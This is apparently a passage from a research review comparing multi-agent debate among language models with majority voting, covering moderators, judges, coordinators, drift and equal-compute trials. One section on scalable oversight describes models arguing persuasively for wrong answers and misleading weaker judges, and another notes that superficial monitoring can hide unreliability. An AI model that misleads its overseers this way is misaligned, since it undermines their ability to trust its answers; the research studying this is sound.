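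A model trained to give correct answers after reading its peers' answers might learn to copy the majority. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, designed a reward to prevent this. They trained three copies of a very small model to answer first and three others, called critics, to revise. A critic's score for correctness is 2 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus twice the share of first answers that were right. A critic scores 0 for repeating a correct answer when all the first answers were right, 2 for finding the correct answer when they were all wrong, and −2 for giving a wrong answer when they were all right. A smaller term rewards brevity.

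Accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 39.9% to 41.9%, and the critics improved on the first answers more often than the critics of any other model compared. This supports the idea behind the reward, but the gain is small. The scores are averages over individual agents' answers, without a vote, so we can't tell from them whether critics beat voting.

### Debate among models that grade answers

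Developers often use language models to grade other models' outputs, and a panel of graders can vote or debate. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared voting with debate in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. The debaters are themselves the judges. Seven copies of a model give verdicts, read one another's responses and revise for up to ten rounds, and the majority decides if they still disagree.

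Hu and colleagues report that debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lost in six and tied in one. The results depended heavily on the model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model, debate won on all six benchmarks, by 0.8 to 4.1 points. The largest gain was on LLMBar, which tests whether a model can judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. Accuracy there rose from 77.8% to 81.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, debate lowered accuracy on the reasoning test BIG-Bench from 81.8% to 74.0%. Most of the gains are smaller than the reported margins of error, but Gemini's six wins out of six are unlikely to be luck. Debate can also produce many more verdicts than the seven counted in the vote, up to 70 over ten rounds.

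They also prove that debate beats a vote over the first answers if at least one agent starts from the right understanding of the task, because a response that fits the right understanding best makes every agent that reads it more inclined towards that understanding. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents' responses are independent once that understanding is fixed. Llama's loss of 7.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance, so these conditions evidently don't always hold. On JudgeBench, another of the tests, most groups were unanimous by round 2, with all seven copies either right or wrong.

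### Teams of different models

Copies of one model often share its mistakes and so are poor at catching them, but a model with different training might spot them at once. Different models should therefore give more varied first answers and better criticism, the two things Zhu and Liu's groups tried to produce in copies. This is why supporters regard mixed teams as the best case for debate.

In an early test by Du and colleagues, Bard solved 11 of 20 school maths problems, ChatGPT solved 14, and the two in debate solved 17. The gain of three problems is encouraging but could easily be luck. In a larger test by Zhang and colleagues, which *PACE* (2026) examines, a program sent each agent's request at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. In every debate design, the mixed debates' average score over nine benchmarks was higher than the mean of the two single-model versions. But in one design,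 AgentVerse, the mixed team did worse than copies of GPT-4o-mini debating each other, so adding a different model can reduce accuracy if that model is weaker. *PACE* also notes that Zhang and colleagues compared mixed debate with single answers and not with a vote.

That omission matters because combining different models can improve a vote even without debate. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) reports votes by three different models of about 30 billion parameters each and by five copies of one of them, Qwen-32B. The mixed team scored 93.4% to the copies' 91.2% on medical exam questions from MMLU, 88.3% to 86.7% on the common-sense test HellaSwag, and 68.7% to 66.3% on another medical test. Some of that lead may exist because the other two models are better at these tests. An experiment can show that debate helps a mixed team only if it compares the team's debate with a vote by the same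 models.

### Products that run several agents on one question

Several products now use more than one agent per request, but their documentation covers who writes the final answer in more detail than whether the agents argue. xAI's *Model Capabilities* comes closest to describing a debate. In Grok 4.20's multi-agent model, several agents "discuss and collaborate", each with its own perspective and findings, and a leader agent combines the discussion into one answer. This could mean several rounds of mutual criticism or a single exchange of reports. Elon Musk gave about as much detail when xAI launched an earlier product, Grok 4 Heavy. According to *Grok Raises Questions, Meta Poaches Talent, California Reframes AI Regulations*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, he said that its agents work in parallel and then settle on an answer by "comparing notes", not by majority vote.

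In OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a root agent splits a task into parts, gives each to a subagent with its own context and combines the results. OpenAI presents the separate contexts as an advantage because unrelated lines of work interfere with one another less. In a code example, OpenAI has GPT-6.2 Sol review a proposed change to a program with three agents, one looking for errors, one for security problems and one for missing tests. The prompt includes an instruction to reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings. This pools the agents' results but doesn't require any reviewer to answer another's argument.

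The open-source system MassGen is much closer to the debates in the research. Every agent works on the whole problem, criticises the others' work and builds on it, and the agents vote when they rate an answer as strong enough. They vote after reading one another's work, so their votes aren't independent in the way Condorcet's theorem requires.

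## Judges, moderators and summaries: messages about messages

In the simplest debates, a fixed program passes on every answer and counts the votes. Many designs give part of this work to extra agents, which summarise the discussion, decide when to end it or pick the winner. These agents write about other messages rather than the problem. In the 1950s the anthropologist Gregory Bateson used the word "metacommunication" for messages about how to interpret other messages, such as the signals animals use to show that a bite is only play.

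The arithmetic example shows how quickly such messages build up. Copy A has answered 236, and copies B and C have answered 246. Those answers are about the sum, while every message in the table is about other messages, with each row forming a layer.

| Layer | Example | What the message is about |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | B writes that A's 305 should be 315 | A's answer |
| Summary | A moderator writes that the agents disagree only about 15 × 21 | The answers and replies |
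| Verdict | A judge picks 246 because B's multiplication is right | The whole discussion, or only the summary |
| Vote count | The program tells the agents that 246 leads by two votes to one | The final numbers |

That makes four layers on top of the answers. If the debate continues, A's next input may contain all of them.

A judge, moderator or summarizer can be useful because fixed rules don't take account of what the copies write. A program set to run three rounds will run all three even if the copies had the right answer after the first. A model that reads the discussion could end it sooner. It could also weigh the copies' reasoning, which a vote ignores, and leave out repeated answers. But that model is often another copy of the same model, with the same weaknesses, and its mistakes can reach all the other copies at once.

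### A moderator that decides when to stop

In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a moderator model to decide when to end a debate. After each round, the moderator reads the question and the debaters' latest answers. It then writes either CONTINUE, which starts another round, or STOP and a final answer.

The moderator was trained on debates over 1,000 questions from school maths and the MMLU exam, with each round used as an example. It earns up to one point for using the right format. It earns another for stopping when at least one debater has the right answer, or for continuing when none has, and a third if it stops and its own answer is correct. It tries each example eight times, and the training reinforces the attempts that score above average. If A and B had both answered 236 and C had correctly answered 246, the moderator would earn the most by stopping and siding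 with C.

The main experiments used two debaters, and a vote between two can't settle a disagreement. A smaller test with three copies of Llama-3.1-8B is fairer to voting:

| Test | Vote after debate (%) | Consensus (%) | Judge without training (%) | Trained moderator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 77.4 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 83.8 |
| Competition maths (AMC) | 18.1 | 20.5 | 24.1 | 22.9 |
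| Competition maths (MATH500) | 23.6 | 23.8 | 31.6 | 35.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 68.2 | 72.0 | 69.6 | 72.6 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.8 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 66.0 |

The trained moderator beat the vote on all five tests. But a single copy that reasoned step by step scored 83.4% on school maths and 33.6% on MATH500, so on those two tests the moderator mostly recovered accuracy that the debate had lost. It beat a single copy by a wider margin, 3 to 6 points, on the other three. The models also ran at temperature 0, which may have weakened the vote, as in Liang and colleagues' tests.

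The trained moderator was good at choosing between the debaters' answers. In the two-debater experiments on MMLU, it gave a wrong final answer in 15 of the 351 debates where a debater had found the right one, compared with 77 of 385 for an untrained moderator. The published counts also imply that it never gave a correct final answer that a debater had not already given. On StrategyQA, it scored 72.0% when it decided both when to end the debate and which answer to give. Its score fell to 66.2% when a vote replaced its final choice, and to 62.0% when it had to choose after a fixed three rounds.

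A moderator has to be trained and requires an extra request per round, though training also taught it to end debates sooner. It looks worthwhile for someone already running debates with small models. Hu and colleagues didn't compare the moderated debate with a larger vote that used the same computation, so their results don't show that debating with a moderator is better than voting.

### Passing on some messages and the last vote

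A layer can also control what the agents read. In *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the program first takes a vote on the latest answers. A filter agent reads the answers and the result, then lists the numbers of the agents whose answers differ most from the majority and from one another. The program passes on those agents' original messages, along with the last vote and an uncertainty score for each answer, based on the probabilities of its tokens.

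Suppose again that A and B have answered 236 and C has answered 246. The filter drops the repeated answer, so A and B receive C's working but not each other's. C receives the full set because it gave the minority answer and its own message would give it no new information.

They tested groups of four copies on six sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to medicine. These are the average scores:

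| Model | Vote on first answers (%) | Ordinary debate (%) | Debate plus last vote (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 57.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 68.1 | 71.1 |

The full method scored highest with every model, 1.1 to 5.9 points above the vote. The comparison somewhat favors the full method, because the vote counted only four answers and, for debates, Nguyen and colleagues report the better of two rounds, which a user without the answer key couldn't identify. Feeding back the vote adds almost no computation, but on its own it helped only the two smallest models and slightly hurt the other two.

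One experiment tested a layer that rewrites messages. The filter wrote out the messages to keep, instead of listing the numbers of the agents who sent them. With the smallest model, accuracy on arithmetic fell from 74.7% to 57.0%, which is worse than an ordinary debate. With Qwen2.5-3B it fell from 79.7% to 74.0%, a drop within the variation between runs. The paper attributes the decline to inconsistent formatting, which lost information. A stronger model would probably copy more reliably, but a summary changes the text even when it is accurate. Selecting among the original messages is safer when they fit in the context window.

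### A coordinator that assigns the work

A coordinator divides a task, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with several kinds of team on six tests where agents use tools over many steps, including analysing company finances, fixing software and making objects in the game Minecraft. Every system could use about the same number of tokens.

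They report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator only 4.4 times. These factors are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not ratios of wrong answers. The average failure rates differed much less. A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, independent agents 63.0% and teams with a coordinator 53.7%. So the coordinator prevented almost all the extra failures, but the team did no better than a single agent and needed 27.7 turns instead of 7.2.

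The program joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so their poor result isn't evidence against majority voting. The coordinator's advantage over them also doesn't carry over to ordinary debates, where Choi and colleagues found that exchanges among peers did better than debates run through a central agent.

These averages combine very different results across tasks. On financial analysis, a coordinator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, because separate agents could research regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. In Minecraft, it cut success from 56.8% to 28.2%. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. The coordinator gave the lookup to one agent and an inventory check to another, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

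A coordinator is therefore worth using on work that splits into separate parts, which a sum like the one given to A, B and C doesn't. When agents under a coordinator could also write to one another, they took 44.3 turns and succeeded slightly less often. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, rose from 1.8% to 12.4%.

### A judge who can't see everything

Researchers first studied debate before a judge as a way for people to supervise models more capable than they are. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an early experiment with members of New York University's debate team. The judges had to answer questions about a story they couldn't read. They did significantly better after hearing two opponents debate than after hearing a single consultant, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

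When Khan et al. used models as debaters, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This fits the idea that an opponent protects the judge from a skilful but wrong argument. But in the main experiments the judge again couldn't read the source text and depended on the debaters for quotations from it.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine sets, and four models acted as judges. When the judge couldn't see the source text, a debate helped every judge except the weakest, but letting the judge read the text helped more than the debate did. On text questions with no hidden source, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage over answering directly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro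 was less accurate when it judged copies of itself than when it answered directly.

That last result is the most relevant to copies of one model. If C judges a debate between A and B about the sum, it has the same question and abilities as they do, so it could work out the answer itself. A judge is worth adding when the debaters have information that it lacks. When they don't, the evidence that an untrained judge helps is weak.

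Judges did not do significantly better after three rounds of argument than after one, and asking them to reason before deciding made no difference or lowered their accuracy. When a model had chosen a wrong answer and argued for it, judges noticed far more often if an opponent replied, which was debate's one clear advantage over a consultant. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges would improve with training, since models mostly learn to answer questions and not to assess debates. The trained moderator's results support this, although the gains came from small models.

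### Voting or agreeing

A debate also needs a rule for turning several answers into one. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven rules using three agents that all ran on Llama 3 8B. In a consensus debate, each agent marks whether it agrees with the previous message, and the debate ends once more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents agree, depending on the rule. In a voting debate, the agents talk for three rounds and then vote, with another round if they tie.

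"Voting or Consensus? Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Debate" reports that voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 percentage points on reasoning tasks, while consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on knowledge tasks. Voting's lead on reasoning tasks varied widely, from 26.4 points on murder mysteries to 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on StrategyQA. On the murder mysteries, consensus scored 28.4%, slightly less than a single copy that reasoned step by step, so the discussion had achieved nothing there. The lead of consensus on knowledge tasks is about as large as the variation between runs.

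Consensus debates took 1.42 rounds on average and voting debates took 3.38, so the consensus groups usually accepted one of the first proposals. Consensus therefore needs less computation, but its weakness on reasoning may come as much from stopping too early as from the rule itself. The agents also agreed readily when voting. Under approval voting, which let them back any number of answers, they often backed all of them, and 59% of the debates ended without a decision.

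Kaesberg and colleagues found that holding more rounds before the vote slightly lowered accuracy. This is weak evidence by itself, because they tested one to ten rounds only on StrategyQA, and accuracy jumped at the tenth. Having every agent draft an answer before reading the others' raised scores by up to 3.3%, which fits the case for keeping first answers separate.

### Discussions that drift off the task

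*Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence against long debates. Three agents running on Llama-3.1-70B, each with a different expert persona, discussed every question for seven turns and voted after each turn. FOCUS is the score after one turn minus the score after the previous turn. If the group changes its answer from 246, which is correct, to 236, which is wrong, FOCUS is 0 − 1 = −1. A discussion has "problem drift" when its FOCUS values add up to less than zero over a series of turns.

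Of 5,486 discussions about knowledge and reasoning questions, 286 improved and 411 got worse. The other 87% stayed about the same, so the extra turns made little difference for most questions. Stopping after the first vote would have given up the 286 improvements but avoided the 411 losses.

Between 7% and 16% of discussions on these questions drifted at some point, as did 21% of those on an instruction-following test. The rates for summaries, paraphrases and translations were 75–89%, but these are probably inflated because such texts are scored by their similarity to a reference text, so a harmless change of wording can count as drift. The share of drifting discussions that recovered ranged from 9% for translation to 45% for questions about ethics.

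Eight experts read drifting discussions to find out why they had failed. The most common problems were lack of progress (35% of cases), poor feedback (26%) and lack of clarity (25%). In one example, an agent playing an English instructor made a logical error and the other two agents accepted it without question. The set-up may have contributed. Agents could see only the previous turn and its winning answer, so they would soon be unable to see a good solution that had lost one vote.

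Becker and colleagues tried to correct drift by adding a judge and an adviser. The judge compares the solutions from successive turns, and if the later one seems worse, the adviser, a fourth agent, tells the group how to get back on track. The advice reduced the number of drifting discussions by 31%. This helps groups that have to keep talking, but for questions with a single short answer, stopping earlier takes less compute and prevents more of the damage.

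### What gets lost between agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. Flaws in system design accounted for 44.2% of the failures, breakdowns between agents for 32.3% and inadequate checking for 23.5%. Most of these systems divided a job among agents with different roles, so the shares may differ for debates. The high share for design is still a reason to simplify a system before adding an agent to check it, especially since Cemri and colleagues also found that verifiers miss errors.

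A vote count, or a summary that says only "most agents agree on 246", leaves out the reasons, so A would learn that 246 is ahead but not that 15 × 21 is 315. Replies can also suppress a correct minority view, as criticism from peers did in one case described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In another of its cases, a chain of agents produced a confident probability although no later agent had checked whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. In a third, agents trying to agree were drawn towards the midpoint of their estimates. These are single cases, so they show that such problems happen but not how often.

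Some layers fail simply because of formatting errors. In AgentVerse, one agent recruits the others and has to list them in a set format. *MASLab* (2025) examined the error logs and found that with Qwen2.5-14B, more than half of the failures on MMLU-Pro and a maths test were format errors that left the system without a final answer. A program can detect a badly formatted list and request a new one, but it can't easily tell when a well-formatted summary leaves out the one correct step. Every summary also makes it harder to trace an error to its source.

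*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication breakdowns using only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. It is useful for tracing how an error spreads, but the same breakdowns may be just as common in discussions that end in a correct answer. Researchers would need to count them in both kinds of discussion to learn which ones a moderator should watch for. The paper also warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable system look trustworthy.

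## Does debate beat voting at the same cost?

In many of the results that favour debate, the debate generated more answers than the vote. Giving both methods the same number of answers or tokens removes this advantage. In the trials that come closest to doing so, debate has mostly tied with voting or done slightly worse. A simple mathematical argument may explain this, but it rests on an assumption that supporters of debate reject.

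### Why reading peers may leave accuracy unchanged

The mathematics comes from Choi and colleagues' model of debate, in which an agent adds one point to an answer each time it reads it. Suppose an agent has 3 points for the right answer, 246, and 2 for the wrong one, 236, so it is right with probability 0.6. It reads the answer of one peer with the same points. With probability 0.6 the peer answers 246, and the agent then has 4 points out of 6 for the right answer. With probability 0.4 the peer answers 236, and the agent has 3 out of 6. On average, its chance of being right is

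0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6,

which is what it was before.

The general proof has the same steps. Let the agent have *a* points for the right answer out of a total of *S*, so that its chance of being right is p = a/S. It reads n answers and adds n points, so its new total is S + n whether those answers are right or wrong. If the agents that wrote them are right with probability p on average, the expected number of right answers among them is np. The agent's expected chance of being right after reading is therefore

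(a + np)/(S + n) = (pS + np)/(S + n) = p.

The same calculation applies to every later round. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Its expected next value always equals its present one, as with a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. An agent can become more or less accurate during a debate, but the expected change is zero.

The proof assumes that each agent's accuracy equals the average accuracy of the agents it reads. This holds when identical copies all read one another, but it can fail when each copy reads only some of the others. Suppose four copies, A, B, C and D, sit in a ring. Each starts with one point out of two for the right answer and reads its own answer and those of its two neighbours. If only A answers correctly, A and its neighbours B and D end up with 2 points out of 5, while C has 1 out of 5. In the next exchange, C's expected accuracy rises because it reads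 B and D, which are more accurate, while the expected accuracy of B and D falls because they read C. In this case the changes cancel out across the group.

The more important assumption is that every answer adds exactly one point, however good the reasoning behind it. Suppose instead that a right answer comes with a more convincing argument and adds two points. The agent then moves to 5/7 with probability 0.6 or to 3/6 with probability 0.4, and its average chance of being right rises to 62.9%. If wrong answers add two points and right answers add one, the average falls to 57.1%. The theorem therefore applies to agents that count their peers' answers and ignore the arguments, and experiments have to show whether real models do more than that.

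The theorem also covers only a single agent's accuracy, not a vote's. If three agents each start with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and each reads all three answers, including its own, each is still right 60% of the time on average. But the accuracy of a vote among them falls from 64.8% to 64.2%, because all three have added the same points and are now more likely to be wrong together.

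Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five copies over five rounds of debate and describe the results as essentially flat. Most of them are, but the average can evidently move in either direction in real debates. On formal logic, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, and on arithmetic, Llama3.1-8B's rose from 63.4% to 69.8% in one round. Qwen's published series for arithmetic starts at 54.0%, although a single copy scored 81.4%, so the series probably begins after the first exchange and leaves out a large initial loss.

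### Five copies on seven benchmarks

In their main trial, Choi and colleagues compared a vote among five copies with several kinds of debate among five copies. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after two rounds of debate:

| Task | One copy (%) | Debate among peers (%) | Debate through a central agent (%) | Vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 43.0 | 99.0 |
| School maths | 87.1 | 88.7 | 73.0 | 94.0 |
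| Medical exam questions | 78.7 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 79.4 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 47.6 | 54.0 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 78.8 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 80.3 |
| Common sense | 81.5 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 83.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful or harmless reply | 47.7 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 48.7 |
| Average | 72.05 | 73.77 | 65.51 | 76.91 |

Voting has the best average, but only because of the two maths tasks. On the other five, debate among peers won four and tied one, averaging 70.3% against 69.1% for voting. Debate got only eight more questions right out of 300 on common sense, and two or three more on each of the other three tasks it won. Another table in the paper gives 52.4% for the same debate on formal logic, which would turn its win there into a loss.

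With Llama3.1-8B, voting beat debate more clearly, averaging 72.4% to debate's 69.3% and scoring higher on five of the seven tasks. Voting also used less computation, because it needed only five answers, while two rounds of debate add ten revisions to those five. With more rounds of debate, Qwen's average fell to 71.1% after three rounds and 70.5% after five.

Debate starts from the same answers that the vote counts, so its large loss on arithmetic is surprising. Choi and colleagues limited every reply to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some revised answers before they reached the result. The gap almost disappears with more capable models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on school maths with a vote and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. With three copies of GPT-4, voting and one round of debate were within one point of each other on all four tasks tested.

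The way a program extracts the final answer can determine whether debate or voting scores higher. When Choi and colleagues told every agent to put its answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate on school maths by 94.0% to 88.7%. When they switched to the extraction method from Du and colleagues' original study, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. A single copy's score also fell from 87.1% to 66.2%, because the program marked right answers wrong when it failed to find them. This casts some doubt on the four-point lead for debate that Du and colleagues reported on school maths.

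Choi and colleagues also tried to make debate favour correct answers. In one version, an agent that agreed with the last majority kept its answer. In another, every agent had a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer. Both raised the average after two rounds to about 76.3%, which is better than ordinary debate but slightly below the vote. When the experimenters used the answer key to lock in every correct answer, the average reached 82.9% after five rounds. That figure is weak evidence that the arguments help, because an agent that keeps any correct answer it produces will improve with repeated attempts even if its peers are no help.

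### What earlier debates were compared with

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, offer one explanation for debate's early reputation. They tested five debate designs on nine benchmarks with four models, using about six requests per question. With GPT-4o-mini, the debates beat a single answer given without step-by-step reasoning in 34 of 45 comparisons, which matches earlier findings. But when the single answer did use step-by-step reasoning, no design had a statistically clear win over it in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

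The vote usually did better still. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.1% with a vote, 80.7% with one step-by-step answer and 74.7% with Du and colleagues' debate. The exceptions were in math and programming, where one would expect criticism to help. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Du and colleagues' debate scored 75.4% and the vote 74.0%. On HumanEval, a programming test, the AgentVerse design scored 85.6% and one step-by-step answer 78.1%. Zhang and colleagues report no vote for programming, where correct programs rarely have the same text. Debate may have a real advantage there, but AgentVerse did worse than a single answer on MBPP, the other programming test.

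### Nine answers against nine answers

The largest trial to compare debate and voting with equal numbers of answers is in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, by Ferreira, Liu and Zheng. They tested 23 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, on 100 questions per task. In each debate, three copies of a model answered once per round for three rounds, producing nine answers. The vote counted nine separate answers from the same model.

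| Task | One agent (%) | Debate (%) | Vote over nine answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

The only statistically clear difference is on common sense, where voting did better. Debate therefore improved on a single agent, but so did voting with the same number of answers.

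Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, counting everything the models read and wrote, and took 1.6 times as long. The models wrote about as many tokens under both methods, but in a debate they also had to read their peers' answers in every round. Debate would often cost less than 3.4 times as much as voting, because providers usually charge less for tokens that a model reads than for tokens it writes.

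In the debates, agents changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. This looks like evidence against the martingale theorem, under which the two kinds of change should balance. It is weaker evidence that debate improved the group's answer, because some of the agents that corrected themselves will have joined a majority that was already right.

Almost all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams of different models, a vote on the three first answers was right 84.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% for three more rounds. Each round adds three answers, so a larger vote without debate might have produced even that first gain. For anyone who runs a debate, one revision is usually enough.

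Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that makes debate look worse than it is. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per turn. When the transcript nearly filled the context window, the agents had no room to reply and returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong without reporting a problem. This affected five models. In debates among seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, 93% to 100% of final answers were empty on three tasks. Debates among copies of one model trailed the vote by 1.84 points in the first runs, but when Ferreira and colleagues repeated the affected runs with a larger window, the gap was 0.06 points. Other studies that report a loss for debate may contain the same error, especially if they ran long debates between reasoning models.

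The results for biographies are less informative. According to a panel of models, 55.6% of the checkable claims were accurate after a debate and 54.6% when one agent wrote alone, so debate gave almost none of the improvement that Du and colleagues had reported. Nine separate biographies scored 64.6%, but the panel pooled their claims instead of choosing one biography or combining them into a single text, so a user who wants one biography couldn't get that result from a vote.

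### Reading takes tokens that could go to reasoning

Comparing debate and voting with the same number of answers still favours debate if the tokens used for reading aren't counted. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives a proof for the case where they are. Suppose five agents each have 4,000 tokens for reading and writing, and each answer is 500 tokens long. In a debate, an agent uses 2,000 tokens to read its four peers' answers and has 2,000 left for its own reasoning. In a vote, it can use all 4,000 for reasoning. If longer reasoning never makes an agent less accurate, the vote must do at least as well as the debate.

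The proof doesn't apply when peers' answers raise the highest accuracy an agent could reach by thinking for longer. For instance, an agent that doesn't know a fact may never recall it however long it reasons, but could read it in a peer's answer. The compute spent on reading also matters less once more reasoning has stopped helping.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, measured this levelling off. They gave one agent and several kinds of team the same maximum number of thinking tokens, from 100 to 10,000, on questions that require several linked facts. In the debate, two agents answered and criticised each other, and another agent wrote the final answer. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the single agent scored 41.8% and the debate 38.8% with 1,000 tokens, compared with 42.7% and 42.0% with 5,000. Dividing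 the tokens between debaters therefore reduced accuracy mainly when the limit was low.

Debate was the best of the team designs and did particularly well with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, the harder set. With 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0%, compared with 41.9% for the single agent and 45.5% for a single agent told to think more thoroughly. It had the highest score there at five of the six budgets, but its lead exceeded statistical error only at the smallest. Prompt tokens didn't count toward the budget, so the debaters could read each other's answers without using any of it.

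We can't tell from these results whether debate beats voting, because Tran and Kiela didn't test voting. In the design closest to it, several agents answered separately and a judge model picked one answer. Debate beat this design at every budget below 10,000 tokens, and the two tied at 10,000. The difference may be due more to the judge than to the agents answering separately.

Tran and Kiela also argue from information theory that messages between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the text they are based on, so one agent with the full text should do at least as well. This is true of an ideal reader, but it is a weak argument against debate among copies. The copies all have the full question already, and the difficulty is usually in the reasoning, not in missing information.

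### Asking again without showing the peers

Agents can correct mistakes simply by answering again, so their answers may improve during a debate even if their peers contribute nothing. To test for this, a reflection control has agents answer as many times as they would in a debate without seeing their peers' answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this control with five copies of GPT-4o.

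The copies first answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On that fifth, each copy answered again in three tests, starting each time from its own first answer. It saw nothing from its peers in one test, only their chosen options in another, and both their options and their reasoning in the third.

| Condition | Copies that changed their answer (%) | Accuracy of individual copies (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Tokens per question |
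|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers only | – | 36.9 | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Reflection control | 37.0 | 42.2 | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| Peers' options only | 46.9 | 44.5 | 77.18 | 4,522 |
| Peers' options and reasoning | 50.6 | 45.9 | 77.35 | 7,019 |

The figures for individual copies cover only the questions on which the copies disagreed, while the last two columns cover all 4,900 questions. On the disputed questions, 37% of the answers changed without any information from peers. Without this control, those changes would have looked like effects of the debate.

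The full debate and the reflection control both reached 77.35% accuracy, but the debate used 57% more tokens. The vote was correct only in the debate on 107 questions and only in the control on another 107. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is −0.59 to +0.59 points, so reading peers' answers is very unlikely to have a large benefit in this setting.

This is the clearest evidence against ordinary debate, because the individual copies did improve when they read their peers' answers. Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many peers supported a copy's first answer. After reading the full reasoning, copies that started out wrong adopted a right answer 40.4% of the time when at least one peer had it, and copies that started out right adopted a wrong answer 32.1% of the time. This kind of asymmetry would make debate do better than the martingale theorem predicts. But the gap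 was about as large when copies saw only their peers' options (8.8 points, against 8.3 with the reasoning), so the written arguments don't seem to explain it.

The asymmetry also had few chances to help. Among copies that were wrong and kept their answer in the control, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3% faced a majority of peers who were right. In a further test, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to set how many of a copy's four peers were right:

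| Peers with the right answer | Accuracy after reading them (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6 |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0 |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2 |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2 |

To beat a vote, a debate has to let a correct minority persuade the others. Here, a single correct peer rarely persuaded the others, while a correct majority nearly always did. Debate among copies that behave this way does roughly the same thing as counting their votes, but uses more computation.

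Arguments affected the copies, but they could make wrong answers more persuasive. On questions chosen because GPT-4o was easily misled on them, it adopted a peer's wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it saw only the answer and 87.0% when it also saw plausible but false reasoning. Adding the reasoning raised the rate from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. These rates would be lower on ordinary questions, but they show that sharing reasoning isn't necessarily better than sharing only answers.

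The main trial covers one model, one round and multiple-choice questions. Other models react very differently to being asked again. In the reflection control, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%, so researchers need to run the control separately for each model. The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On another test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Hao and colleagues also didn't compare the debate with a larger vote, although the debate used 7,019 tokens per question, enough for ten first answers instead of five.

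### Mixed teams, harder questions and trained debaters

Supporters of debate can reply that most of these trials gave fairly easy questions to copies of a single model with no training in debate. Each of these conditions could hide a real benefit.

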